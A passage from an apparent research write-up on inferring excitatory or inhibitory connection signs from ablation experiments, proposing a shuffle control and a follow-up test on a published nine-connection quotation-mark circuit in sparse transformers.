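| Retrain the network briefly after each ablation | Worms had days to compensate for a lesion |

A final control is to shuffle which result goes with which ablation. The method should then assign almost no signs. If it still assigns many, they come from its assumptions, as ASH's inhibitory sign may have in the worm fits.

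If the method works on XOR networks, the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained would be a good next test. Their nine-connection circuit for quotation marks has only 512 possible sign assignments, and the team has published the correct one. The rest of the model would stay active during the ablations, so the test would also show whether the method works despite signals from outside the circuit.
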